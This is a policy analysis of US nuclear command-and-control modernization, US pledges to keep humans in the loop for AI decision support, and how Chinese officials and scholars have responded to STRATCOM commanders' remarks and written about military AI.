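# Chinese Readings of US Nuclear Command Modernization and of US Statements on AI Decision Support

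## US nuclear command and control, and who speaks for China on it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of sensors, communication links, command centres and procedures used to inform and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. The United States built most of its network during the Cold War and is now replacing large parts of it, while its armed forces are using artificial intelligence for more of their work. In 2024 the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces and for operating NC3, said that AI would help people decide faster but that people would still make the decisions. Chinese diplomats, officers and academics have responded to the modernization and to such statements, and some say that the United States is the main source of nuclear risk from AI. Judging that claim requires knowing what AI does in the US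 system today, what the US government has promised about it, and how far each Chinese speaker represents official policy.

### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows an imagined Russian first strike through the command system that serves the president. The system's operators follow an "always/never rule", which requires that a weapon always be usable when the president orders it and never otherwise. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite an estimate that the network includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Decision support, meaning software that sorts information, assesses a situation or suggests options to a person who decides, could be used at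 almost every step.

Infrared satellites first detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then pick up the missile in flight. An intercontinental missile leaves 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and one launched from a submarine may leave only a few. Software already does the first sorting by automatically raising an alert when a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold.

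A training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 produced false signs of a Soviet attack and put nuclear forces on heightened alert. The Defense Department then issued guidance calling for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Machine learning could help by telling a launch from a solar reflection, or a warhead from a decoy. Hays says that any merging of data must keep the separate confirmations intact. A program that blended the streams too early could make a single error look like agreement between satellite and radar.

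The alert goes to command centres, chiefly the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Computers calculate where and when each missile will land, and officers compare the tracks with intelligence reports and data from other sensors. If the warning still appears credible, a series of conferences begins. Participants first assess the warning data. As the evidence strengthens, they coordinate the response in a missile attack conference, then oversee the sending of orders in a final conference. The president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and STRATCOM join by secure line and follow a script. AI could assess the situation at this stage, for example by estimating how likely an alert is to be genuine.

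A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president confirms his or her identity with codes on a card, the "biscuit", and chooses among options that planners prepared in advance or that STRATCOM has adapted to the crisis. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would launch on confirmed warning, after the first detonations, or only after the whole attack is over. AI could help prepare the president's options by simulating an adversary's reaction to each one or by proposing options that the staff had overlooked, but the president would still make the choice.

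Specialists disagree about whether this would give a president more time. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people. Some participants in a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists feared instead that fast machine analysis would push leaders to decide faster too, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They also raised automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over a person's. The group saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and logistics, and more in using it for planning, targeting and decision support, where good data are scarce and nobody may have time to check the result.

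Once the president decides, the Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. Software can already compose the message after a human has made the decision. The message travels by several routes at once, including satellites, ground radio and E-6B aircraft, which trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Launch crews check it against sealed codes, and two people must act independently before a launch can proceed. Most US weapons also carry electronic locks that open only with an authorized code. Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back. AI might reroute messages around jamming or spot a forged one. Hays points out, though, that the locks' designers meant them to slow the process down, so software tuned for speed would work against their purpose.

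### What the United States is replacing, and at what cost

The most obvious reason for rebuilding the system is its age. Many components are still analog, and the E-4B aircraft that would carry the country's leaders in a nuclear war use the Boeing 747-200 airframe. Another reason is that the current satellites were planned on the assumption that nobody would attack them, and China and Russia now test and field anti-satellite weapons. John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, called the main warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". China criticises the programme, but its own weapons are one of the reasons for it. Adding digital equipment also creates a new risk, because each connection between old and new components is a possible way in for a cyberattack.

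The main programmes cover the stages a warning passes through, from detection to communications to the leadership. For detection, the Space Force is buying Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites and a new ground system, FORGE, to process what they collect. The Space Development Agency is adding many smaller tracking satellites. For communications, the Evolved Strategic Satcom constellation is to replace the present protected satellites by the 2030s. The contract for its first two satellites, awarded in July 2025, is worth $2.8 billion. For the leadership, the Air Force awarded a $13 billion contract in 2024 for aircraft to replace the E-4B. Older radars and the E-6B fleet are receiving upgrades.

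The Pentagon certifies its present warning satellites for nuclear use through a long and formal process. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to data from smaller satellites that lack this certification. If AI merges the data, it will in effect assign the weights.

In the latest official estimate, from April 2025, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2025) put the cost of operating and modernizing US nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034 at $946 billion, about $95 billion a year. Of this, $79 billion, roughly 8 percent, would modernize command, control, communications and early warning systems, while $309 billion would go to new delivery systems and their weapons. CBO allows a further $129 billion for cost growth beyond the budgeted amounts, so the command, control, communications and early warning systems could well cost more than $79 billion.

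### Which uses of AI are real

The documented uses of AI are older and more modest than the public debate suggests. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning relies on rule-based programs, which apply fixed instructions to sensor readings and pass the results to people for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a machine-learning tool at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, where operators previously worked with separate feeds. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also placed existing AI mainly in early warning and signal processing. In a wider survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) adds diagnostics, maintenance, testing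 and management of the warhead stockpile, most of which are only indirectly related to any decision to launch.

In March 2025 STRATCOM told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and it spoke of opportunities to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems, but it named no system or date. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (August 2026) describes a more concrete Air Force goal of a single AI interface for land-based missile maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems.

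The rest is proposals and guesses. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments and to keep re-ranking strike options as intelligence comes in. They acknowledge that secrecy forced them to infer much of this. In one case, they predict that a naval data link will use AI, although its manufacturer does not mention AI. They also treat work by OpenAI and Anthropic with US nuclear laboratories as a sign that advanced AI is very probably already entering NC3. This is weak evidence, because the partnerships they describe concern laboratory research and testing models for nuclear risks.

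Hays is more cautious, writing that STRATCOM is exploring the uses of AI but that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put it into the critical decision points of NC3. The workshop participants knew of no US guidance for judging such proposals and thought much of the network was too old to run modern AI. Mishra and Reiner see more momentum, contrasting the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which did not mention AI directly, with STRATCOM's 2025 statement. The contrast is real, but it shows how openly officers talk about AI and gives little evidence of what they have installed. In November 2026, Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* still described early warning as semi-automated and wrote of what AI "could" improve.

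### The human in the loop

The US commitment on AI and nuclear decisions comes from one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department's public statement of nuclear policy. Under it, the United States will always keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision by the president to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

The word "executing" in the US commitment covers the promise that no machine will launch a missile, which is all that many summaries mention. The word "informing" extends the commitment to the warning, the assessment and arguably the list of options. A program that rated an attack as genuine and sent its rating straight to the president, with no officer in between, would break the commitment even if the president then made a free choice. The commitment does allow a program to do the same work while an officer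 watches. It does not define which actions are "critical", what the human must be able to check, or how much time the human must have to do so.

Congress included a statement of policy on the subject in section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the passage Hays quotes, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. The provision also covers the validation of communications from command authorities. The quoted passage has no equivalent of the review's term "informing", so it is narrower than the review on decision support.

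STRATCOM repeated the 2022 sentence in full in its March 2025 statement to Congress, so the wording outlived the change of president that January. The Trump administration released no posture review in 2025, and Saalman thinks its preference for competitiveness over regulation could mean US positions are shifting. The next defense act became law on December 18, 2025 (Federation of American Scientists, *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*). In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many aimed at faster adoption. One creates a steering committee in which senior Pentagon officials will formulate AI policy, and which could in principle take up nuclear uses. No withdrawal of the 2022 wording has come to light.

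For conventional weapons, the Pentagon applies a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It avoids the phrase "human in the loop" for these weapons, reasoning that nobody can supervise a weapon continuously from launch to impact. Both standards apply within NC3 because many of its systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions. The protected communications satellites, for example, carry mostly conventional traffic. An outsider cannot easily tell which standard governs software that supports both missions.

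### Why a smaller arsenal makes sensors matter

Chinese writers discuss all this in terms that US strategists also use. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to enlarge or improve their arsenals (arms-race stability). Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Counterforce means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces and their command systems. No first use is China's declared policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons, which Beijing restated in two white papers in 2025.

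A state that promises never to fire first needs enough of its weapons to survive an attack, and a small arsenal has few to spare. Better US sensors could find mobile missile launchers, and a faster command system could let US forces strike them before they moved, so a counterforce strike would look more feasible whatever Washington intended. In a 2018 report that Saalman summarizes, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI can do harm by weakening the credibility of a rival's retaliation, even if it does not destroy the rival's ability to retaliate.

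But China is enlarging its arsenal, and outside analysts believe it is developing its own early-warning satellites and new radars.

### Which Chinese sources carry authority

There is no official ranking of Chinese statements on nuclear AI, but they can reasonably be ranked by the speaker's authority to commit the state. Statements by China's leader therefore come first. The main example is from November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader's statement can establish that China has accepted a principle. But it is usually only a sentence or two, often negotiated with another government, and does not show how China's forces apply the principle.

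The next sources are government documents: white papers from the State Council (China's cabinet) and position papers for the United Nations. They are the best evidence of the settled official line, and because they recur, readers can compare the wording from year to year. But they are a poor guide to practice, because a white paper can show what Beijing wants other states to do about AI without showing how the Chinese military uses it. Saalman finds that China's official releases on its nuclear forces have offered guiding principles more than operational details, and most of what outsiders know about Chinese NC3 comes from secondary sources.

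Spokespeople for the foreign and defence ministries also speak for the state, but usually in reply to questions about the day's news. Their answers show how Beijing wants to respond to a particular American act or remark. Much of the language is standard, so a familiar phrase is not evidence of new thinking about AI, nor does avoiding a question reveal a policy.

The military press is a less authoritative source than the ministries. Its leading paper, the *PLA Daily*, belongs to the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces and holds authority over nuclear weapons. Its articles show which themes the military leadership wants officers to read about and which descriptions of the United States it finds acceptable. A signed commentary is still its author's work and is not doctrine. Military textbooks are closer to doctrine, but even the 2020 edition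 of *Science of Military Strategy*, which discusses nuclear posture and deterrence, gives few concrete details about nuclear command, control, and communications.

Researchers at state institutes, such as the military's Academy of Military Science, work close to officials and may advise them. Their studies are useful for understanding the reasoning behind a position, which official texts seldom spell out, but they cannot show whether anyone in power took the advice. An institute's name on the cover identifies the author's employer, but officials may never have approved the argument.

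University scholars have the least authority and the widest range of opinion. The 2018 Tsinghua report contains the warning about retaliation, but also the more hopeful argument that better reconnaissance could give leaders credible information when rivals distrust each other. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University suggested in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Such work is good evidence that Chinese experts disagree, but not, by itself, of what the government has decided.

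The most detailed Chinese studies of US systems tend to come from the people least able to speak for Beijing. These studies also rely heavily on foreign material. Saalman notes that Western writings and US advances inform the Chinese academic literature. A Chinese claim about an American programme may therefore trace back to an American report, in which case it adds a Chinese interpretation but no independent confirmation. Of the three countries in Saalman's survey, the United States publishes by far the most about AI and nuclear forces, with China a distant second and India third. A count of documented uses would therefore make the United States look the most active even if the others were doing just as much in secret.

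## Strategic Command's 2024 remarks on AI and the response in China

General Anthony Cotton, who took command of STRATCOM in December 2022, spoke publicly about AI and nuclear command at least three times in the second half of 2024. On August 13 he briefed reporters at the command's annual deterrence conference. In late October he gave a keynote in Omaha to the officials and contractors who run the Pentagon's intelligence networks. On November 19 he took questions at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each time he said that people would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He was much less specific about what AI would do before they decided, and in Omaha he made his promise while arguing for American superiority.

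Cotton gave the Omaha speech on the morning of October 28, 2024. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* dates it to October 27, the conference's "opening night". But the command's own transcript, Cotton (2024), *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's video, *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference 2024 Day One, Part 3* (2024), are both dated October 28. Cotton began by joking about having walk-on music at eight in the morning, and ClearanceJobs' *Top Defense Leaders Warn of Rising Threats From Russia and China* (2024) also places him in the morning session.

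### What Cotton ruled out

He put this most firmly in Omaha, saying that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us." He made the same point in August and November with a joke about *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer called WOPR controls the US nuclear arsenal. In August he told reporters that visitors to STRATCOM would not find a WOPR there (The Washington Times, 2024), and at CSIS in November he added that they never would. Some people had concluded from the October speech that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision. He replied at CSIS, "That's absolutely not what I said" (U.S. Strategic Command, *Modernizing the Whole Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024).

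WarGames is a poor guide to the dispute, because hardly anyone expects the United States to give a computer control of its missiles. The harder cases are programs that judge whether a warning is genuine or rank one strike option above another. A commander can rule out a system like WOPR, the computer in the film, and still allow any of these programs.

Coverage of the August briefing also suggested that China and Russia might not accept the same limit, but this came mostly from the newspaper. In its opening sentence, the newspaper wrote that US forces prohibit AI from authorizing nuclear operations "even though nuclear-armed adversaries China and Russia may not". Cotton's quoted remarks were milder. He said of adversaries, "I would hope that they understand that as well", and explained that nobody should want a machine to decide on using weapons when it cannot grasp how its decision would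 affect a conflict.

The newspaper based its doubt on a June 2024 statement by Tarun Chhabra, the technology director at the White House National Security Council, that China had rejected the US position on keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions. The newspaper reported that China had done so at talks in Geneva in May, and raised the concern that China might be considering an automatic retaliation system like the one the Soviet Union built. Its only evidence was the refusal, and a government can decline to sign a pledge for many reasons, including dislike of the country proposing it. China no longer maintained the refusal as a declared principle after Xi Jinping's joint statement with Joe Biden that November.

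In August, Cotton said he wanted humans in the loop for "even conventional weapons". His wording was broader than US policy, since the Pentagon avoids the phrase "in the loop" for those weapons. The remark was offhand and not a new rule, but it shows that even the responsible commander could use the term loosely.

He also told reporters that day that the US nuclear force might have to grow and that STRATCOM was analysing whether to add warheads to its land-based missiles. Anyone in Beijing who read the whole article would have seen the promise about AI alongside the possibility of more weapons aimed at China.

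### What he wanted from AI, and what he left open

In Omaha, Cotton said that the command was "developing" AI-enabled, "human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations. He did not say that any were in service. Much of the speech was about the command's inability to get at its own data. He complained of incompatible formats, slow security approvals and staff who still typed in information by hand, and he said there was "a long way to go".

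Cotton was more concrete at CSIS. The command collected terabytes of data that nobody had time to use, and he wanted software to help sort intelligence and reconnaissance reports, track the state of US forces and speed up planning. A command that refused such help, he said, might as well move into a building with rotary phones. If the president told him what he wanted done, Cotton said, he would rather ask for "a couple of minutes" and come back with options than say he needed a couple of hours to work out how to do it.

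That example matters more than the jokes because it puts AI close to the president's choice. As Cotton told it, he must have had in mind a slower crisis or a request that existing plans did not cover, since in an incoming attack the missiles would land long before an answer that took two hours. In a slower crisis, quick staff work could give the president more time to think.

It could also let the command build a new strike plan around fresh reconnaissance, as an attack on mobile missile launchers would require. Cotton never said he wanted faster options for that purpose. But he listed reconnaissance and planning together, and the Washington Times article on his August briefing cited testimony to a congressional commission on China that AI would process sensor data to track mobile missiles and submarines. Chinese planners would have to consider that possible use, whatever Cotton intended.

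Cotton said AI must not make "those decisions", but he did not say whether he meant only the president's decision or also an officer's judgment that a warning is real. He named no system and no test that a tool would have to pass. At CSIS he said he had been among the first senior commanders to write an authoritative document on the "do's and don'ts" of AI in his command, but he did not describe any of its rules.

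Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, accepted Cotton's statement that the tools would analyse information and not launch weapons. He told 404 Media that most of the speech becomes mundane if one replaces "AI" with "computer analysis". A program that searches satellite data for missile launches and estimates where the missiles will land would be unsurprising. He worried about how people would recognize its mistakes. In past false alarms, operators knew that their equipment could fail, and engineers could later trace the error to sunlight on clouds or a broken chip. That knowledge helped the next crew interpret its screens. Machine-learning errors are harder to explain, even afterwards, so he wanted rigorous testing and operators who were familiar with typical failures.

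Cotton had raised a similar concern when he called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Indirect integration is the weakest point in any promise to keep a human in the loop. Suppose that an intelligence agency uses AI to write an assessment, and officers at STRATCOM rely on it as they would on any other report. The AI's error could then reach the president even though nobody has installed AI in the nuclear command system and a person still makes every decision there.

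### An "edge over our adversaries"

The sentence from Omaha that caused the most trouble exists in two versions. In the command's transcript, Cotton says that advanced systems can inform people faster, "but we must always maintain a human decision in the loop." The next sentence begins, "To maximize the adoption of these capabilities and maintain our edge over our adversaries", and concludes that the command must become "data-centric". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* joined the end of the first sentence to the beginning of the second, so that the command must keep a human decision in the loop in order to adopt more AI and stay ahead. Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024) reported the same connection and used it as the summary above the story.

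The transcript is probably right to end the sentence at "loop", but its full stop alone does not prove this. Someone evidently typed the text from a recording, because it contains mishearings such as "Voltus" for VAULTIS, the Pentagon's acronym for its seven data goals. Both versions are grammatical, but Cotton's next remark favours the transcript. He said that reaching this aim would require quick progress on the data goals, which fits a sentence about data but not one about human decisions. 404 Media also ended the sentence at "loop", and its quotations differ slightly from the official text, so they may come from the recording.

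The transcript's version gives the reassuring reading, in which the word "but" makes the human decision a limit on what AI may do. That limit "always" holds, whether or not it helps the United States compete.

Joined together, the words present human control as a way to gain an advantage over rivals. A generous reader might still find that reassuring, since commanders may trust and adopt only tools that leave them in charge. A suspicious reader would notice that this reason for keeping a person in the loop lasts only while it brings an advantage, and would disappear if a rival became faster by automating more of its command system. Chinese studies of US forces draw heavily on Western writing, so an analyst in Beijing could easily have read the magazine's version first.

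Even with the quotation corrected, the speech can reasonably be read as a bid for advantage, because Cotton openly sought one elsewhere in it. He said the United States was ahead in AI and must "maintain and expand that lead". He wanted "decision advantage", meaning the ability to understand a situation and act on it sooner than the opponent. He also argued that technological superiority "creates uncertainty in the calculus of our adversaries", and that this strengthens deterrence.

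The familiar reasoning is that a government unsure its attack would work is less likely to try it. But if Beijing is unsure it could retaliate, it might build more weapons or prepare to launch them earlier. Cotton did not discuss this. He came closer at CSIS, where he remarked that the adversary has "51 percent of a deterrence vote", in the wording of CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). If so, it matters a good deal how an adversary understands American superiority, including how it reads the parts of a speech meant for the speaker's own staff.

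Cotton's audience explains some of his language. He was asking network specialists and companies for help, and trying to recruit some of them, in a setting where everyone talks about staying ahead. He could also point to threats, including a forecast that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030. Still, the reassuring and competitive readings of his remarks are compatible, since he promised that a person would decide and also wanted that person to decide faster than anyone in Beijing or Moscow.

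### Strategic Command in 2025 and 2026

STRATCOM kept both themes in its March 2025 statement to Congress. That month, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed the subject on a panel that Trevithick (2025) described in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. The officers did not speak for STRATCOM, but their remarks help show what the US military means by its promise.

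Major General Ty Neuman, who oversaw plans at the command that runs the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said that the United States would "lose" if it did not consider AI. He wanted software to choose the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces because, he said, no operator could tell which of a hundred signals an enemy had compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop to check whether the data were sound, since a machine's output is only as good as its data. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force staff's senior officer for nuclear matters, told worried listeners that a human, the president, would always be in the loop.

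The human Neuman described is an operator who catches bad data along the way, while Gebara described the person at the end, who would have no way to catch it. The 2022 commitment covers both, but a public assurance about the president alone leaves out the operator, whose role matters most for decision support. Neuman also did not explain how the operator would check the program's choice. If a person cannot tell which routes are safe, it is hard to see how that person could do so in the time available.

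Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025. In House subcommittee testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, Correll listed AI among the technologies changing the character of war. He also said that China was developing anti-satellite weapons and jammers, partly for use against US nuclear command systems. This American argument about vulnerability closely resembles the Chinese one.

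Later in 2026, at the same conference series that Cotton had addressed in Omaha, Correll made a stronger claim about AI than Cotton ever had. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports him saying that the country that first fully harnesses AI "responsibly" for uses that include sensing, planning and command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also wanted the military to integrate AI in a way that preserves human judgment and reduces the risk of miscalculation, and said that AI would not replace people for "key decisions". That last phrase is the outlet's paraphrase and, like "critical" in the 2022 wording, it leaves open what it covers. Both Chinese critics and defenders of the United States would find more to quote in this speech than in Cotton's.

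### What reached Chinese readers

Searches have found no report on any of Cotton's three appearances from Xinhua, the state news agency, from the *PLA Daily* or its website China Military Online, or from the *Global Times*, a nationalist party-owned paper. They have also found none from *Reference News*, which translates foreign reporting for Chinese readers, or The Paper, a Shanghai news site. This is weak evidence that the outlets ignored him, because the searches return almost only English-language pages and could easily miss a short item in *Reference News*. Without the Chinese texts, it is unclear whether editors kept or cut the promise of a human decision.

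Chinese specialists at least had access to the promise. Saalman found that Chinese papers on military AI summarize Western reports on how it could improve detection, tracking and strikes, and also cite statements on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions. She does not connect these papers to Cotton in particular, but her finding makes it unlikely that Chinese censors kept the American position from experts.

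Chinese authors could know of the promise about human decisions and still give it little weight. In *The Impact of AI in US Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability*, a Chinese-language article, the Shanghai academics Ding and Jiang (2025) begin by accusing Washington of letting AI spread from conventional into nuclear weapons to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. This reading is much closer to Cotton's words about superiority than to his words about human decisions.

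Chinese media sometimes respond directly to a STRATCOM commander. In August 2021, the *Global Times* published *US Strategic Command General Aspires To Muddy the Water of Nuclear Arsenals* (Hu, 2021), by its then editor, Hu Xijin. As the title shows, the dispute was about the size of arsenals, which was also the subject when China's defence ministry addressed US nuclear policy in the autumn of 2024.

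### What the defence ministry answered

On October 31, three days after the Omaha speech, a reporter asked Zhang Xiaogang, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, about a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that China was rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal, and about figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that put the world total at 12,121 warheads. The question did not mention AI or Cotton. Zhang replied that the United States holds a "flashlight" only to the conduct of others, according to the ministry's report, *The US Holds a 'Flashlight' only to Check out on Others* (2024). He pointed to the size of the US arsenal, its policy of possible first use, its nuclear threats and its alleged encouragement of proliferation. He said China keeps its forces at the minimum level that its security requires.

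The Chinese version, *美国在核问题上拿着手电筒只照别人不照自己*, includes a clause that the English omits, in which Zhang says American conduct seriously damages global strategic security and stability. This is the closest he comes to the terms Chinese scholars use to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, but the causes he gives for the damage are all older ones. Neither the reporter nor the spokesman raised American nuclear AI, so it is inaccurate to cite the flashlight remark as China's answer to it.

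Zhang returned to the theme on December 21, after the Pentagon published its annual report on the Chinese military. He called the United States "the greatest threat to global security", according to Xinhua's *Defense ministry slams US report on Chinese military development* (2024). He cited American wars, efforts to overthrow governments, arms sales to Taiwan, and the world's most advanced nuclear arsenal combined with a first-use policy. Xinhua's account contains nothing about AI. The official argument that the United States is the chief danger was therefore already complete without AI, and a later Chinese text that adds AI may reflect this settled view more than anything new in the US command system.

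The ministry held its monthly press conference on November 28, between these two replies and nine days after Cotton's appearance at CSIS. The full transcript, Wu (2024), *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28*, contains about twenty exchanges. No reporter asked the spokesman, Wu Qian, about AI in nuclear command, and he did not bring it up. One question concerned the Xi–Biden meeting in Lima, where the two leaders had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons less than two weeks before. Wu answered with general remarks on military relations and did not mention the nuclear statement. Intelligent machines came up only when he praised the unmanned vessels and robot "wolves" on display at China's Zhuhai airshow.

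The transcript also shows that the ministry was willing to respond to an American commander's remarks. A reporter asked about a warning from Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, that Russia might help China build better submarines. Wu replied that such remarks were full of "zero-sum mindset and Cold War mentality". He would very likely have answered a question about Cotton in a similar way, which would have revealed just as little about Chinese thinking on AI.

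No reply to Cotton from any Chinese ministry has come to light, so no known text supports a claim that the Chinese government condemned his remarks. Beijing may still have been concerned or doubted what he said, and officials may have raised the matter in private. Explanations for the public silence are conjecture. The simplest is that spokespeople answer what reporters ask, and reporters tend to ask about American claims concerning China's own forces. Officials may also have wanted to avoid questions about AI in China's command system. According to The Washington Times, Chinese officials have said that merely discussing such systems with Washington would undermine deterrence. After Lima, it would also have been awkward to attack a general for a principle that Xi had just endorsed.

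Cotton's one request that called for a Chinese answer was for talks. At CSIS, he was asked whether Beijing would respect the Cold War understanding that nuclear rivals leave each other's warning and communications satellites alone. He said he hoped so, and that he "would love to have a dialogue" with his Chinese counterparts about which lines not to cross. On November 28 a reporter told Wu, without naming anyone, that people on the American side were calling for military talks, and asked for China's position. Wu said that talks need a favourable atmosphere, that China's core interests are inviolable, and that the United States knew best what it had done to harm them.

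## Chinese government documents on military AI

Chinese ministries may not have responded to General Cotton, but the Chinese government has written about military AI at some length. Between 2021 and 2025 it issued a position paper, a governance initiative, a submission to the United Nations and a white paper with a chapter on the subject. Each time it asked all countries, "especially" the major ones, for care or restraint. It did not name the United States in any of its AI proposals or say in them that people must control the use of nuclear weapons.

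### Four texts in four years

China submitted the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) in Geneva on December 13, 2021, to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Xinhua (2021) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI. In it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". The ministry warned of miscalculation, lost trust, escalating conflicts and damage to the strategic balance. It also asked all countries never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, to avoid fielding dangerous technologies too early, and to help write universal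 rules.

Xi Jinping announced the next text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, at the Belt and Road Forum on October 18, 2023, and China (2023) sent it to the UN Secretary-General five days later. It is mostly about civilian AI. Its one sentence on military uses calls on all countries, again "especially major countries", to adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude", and does not mention absolute advantage. Much of the rest concerns access to technology. China opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, along with "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a complaint that fits US limits on chip exports.

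China repeated the phrase about advantage in April 2025, when it answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI under resolution 79/239. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that countries, especially major ones, should not seek "absolute military advantage through AI" or undermine "the legitimate security interests of others". The second clause was new, and it links one country's advantage to the harm it does to others, which is how Chinese strategists usually describe a threat to their ability to retaliate.

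Seven months later, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years (Rust, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, 2025). The chapter on AI keeps the request for prudence but omits the phrase about absolute advantage. The government instead promises that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same sentence adds that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning armed forces that use AI, in line with world trends and its own needs.

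| Text | Asked of all states | Asked above all of major powers | Is the United States named? | What people must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 position paper | Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony; help write universal rules | Prudence; no search for "absolute military advantage" | No | "Relevant weapon systems", with the ability to suspend them at any time |
| 2023 Initiative | Share AI knowledge; form no exclusive groups; discuss a UN institution | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI | No | AI in general, in a passage for developers |
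| 2025 submission | Sort military AI by risk; support the UN's role | No search for "absolute military advantage through AI" | No | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| 2025 white paper | Obey international law; build a framework on broad consensus | A prudent and responsible approach | Yes, but not in the chapter on AI | "All relevant weapons systems" |

On AI, China asks no more of the major powers than of other countries. The word "especially" adds emphasis but no extra duty. On nuclear disarmament, however, the white paper gives the countries with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, a "special and primary" responsibility to make deep cuts first.

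### Human control of which weapons

The 2021 paper was a contribution to a treaty on conventional weapons, so it is not surprising that it doesn't mention nuclear ones. Its wording on human control also suits conventional arms better. The ministry required control of "relevant weapon systems" and wanted efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". A missile force could not meet that second condition after launch, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled as a drone can. The ministry never defined "relevant", but it was probably thinking of drones and other autonomous weapons.

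That explanation does not fit China's 2025 reply to the UN. The UN had asked about AI and international peace and security in general, and China replied five months after Xi's Lima statement with Joe Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The reply lists China's earlier contributions to the subject, naming the 2021 paper and the 2023 Initiative but not the Lima statement. In it, China again calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems". The Chinese text, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses the same phrase, 相关武器系统, so the translator did not introduce the vagueness.

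The white paper's chapter on military AI also does not mention the Lima statement. Saalman treats this as a return to a broader formula and as a sign that China's position is "subject to ambiguity and change". That may read too much into the omission. "Relevant weapon systems" could include nuclear ones, neither 2025 text contradicts what Xi affirmed, and a government may see no need to repeat a bilateral statement in a general document. But a year after Lima, China had still not written the nuclear commitment into its own published policy on military AI, where it would have applied regardless of who was US president.

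The requirement about suspension also disappeared from both 2025 texts. It was the most concrete part of the original, since an inspector could at least check whether a weapon has a way to stop it. The white paper replaces it with a purpose, to "prevent unauthorized actions". The requirement may have been dropped simply to shorten the sentence.

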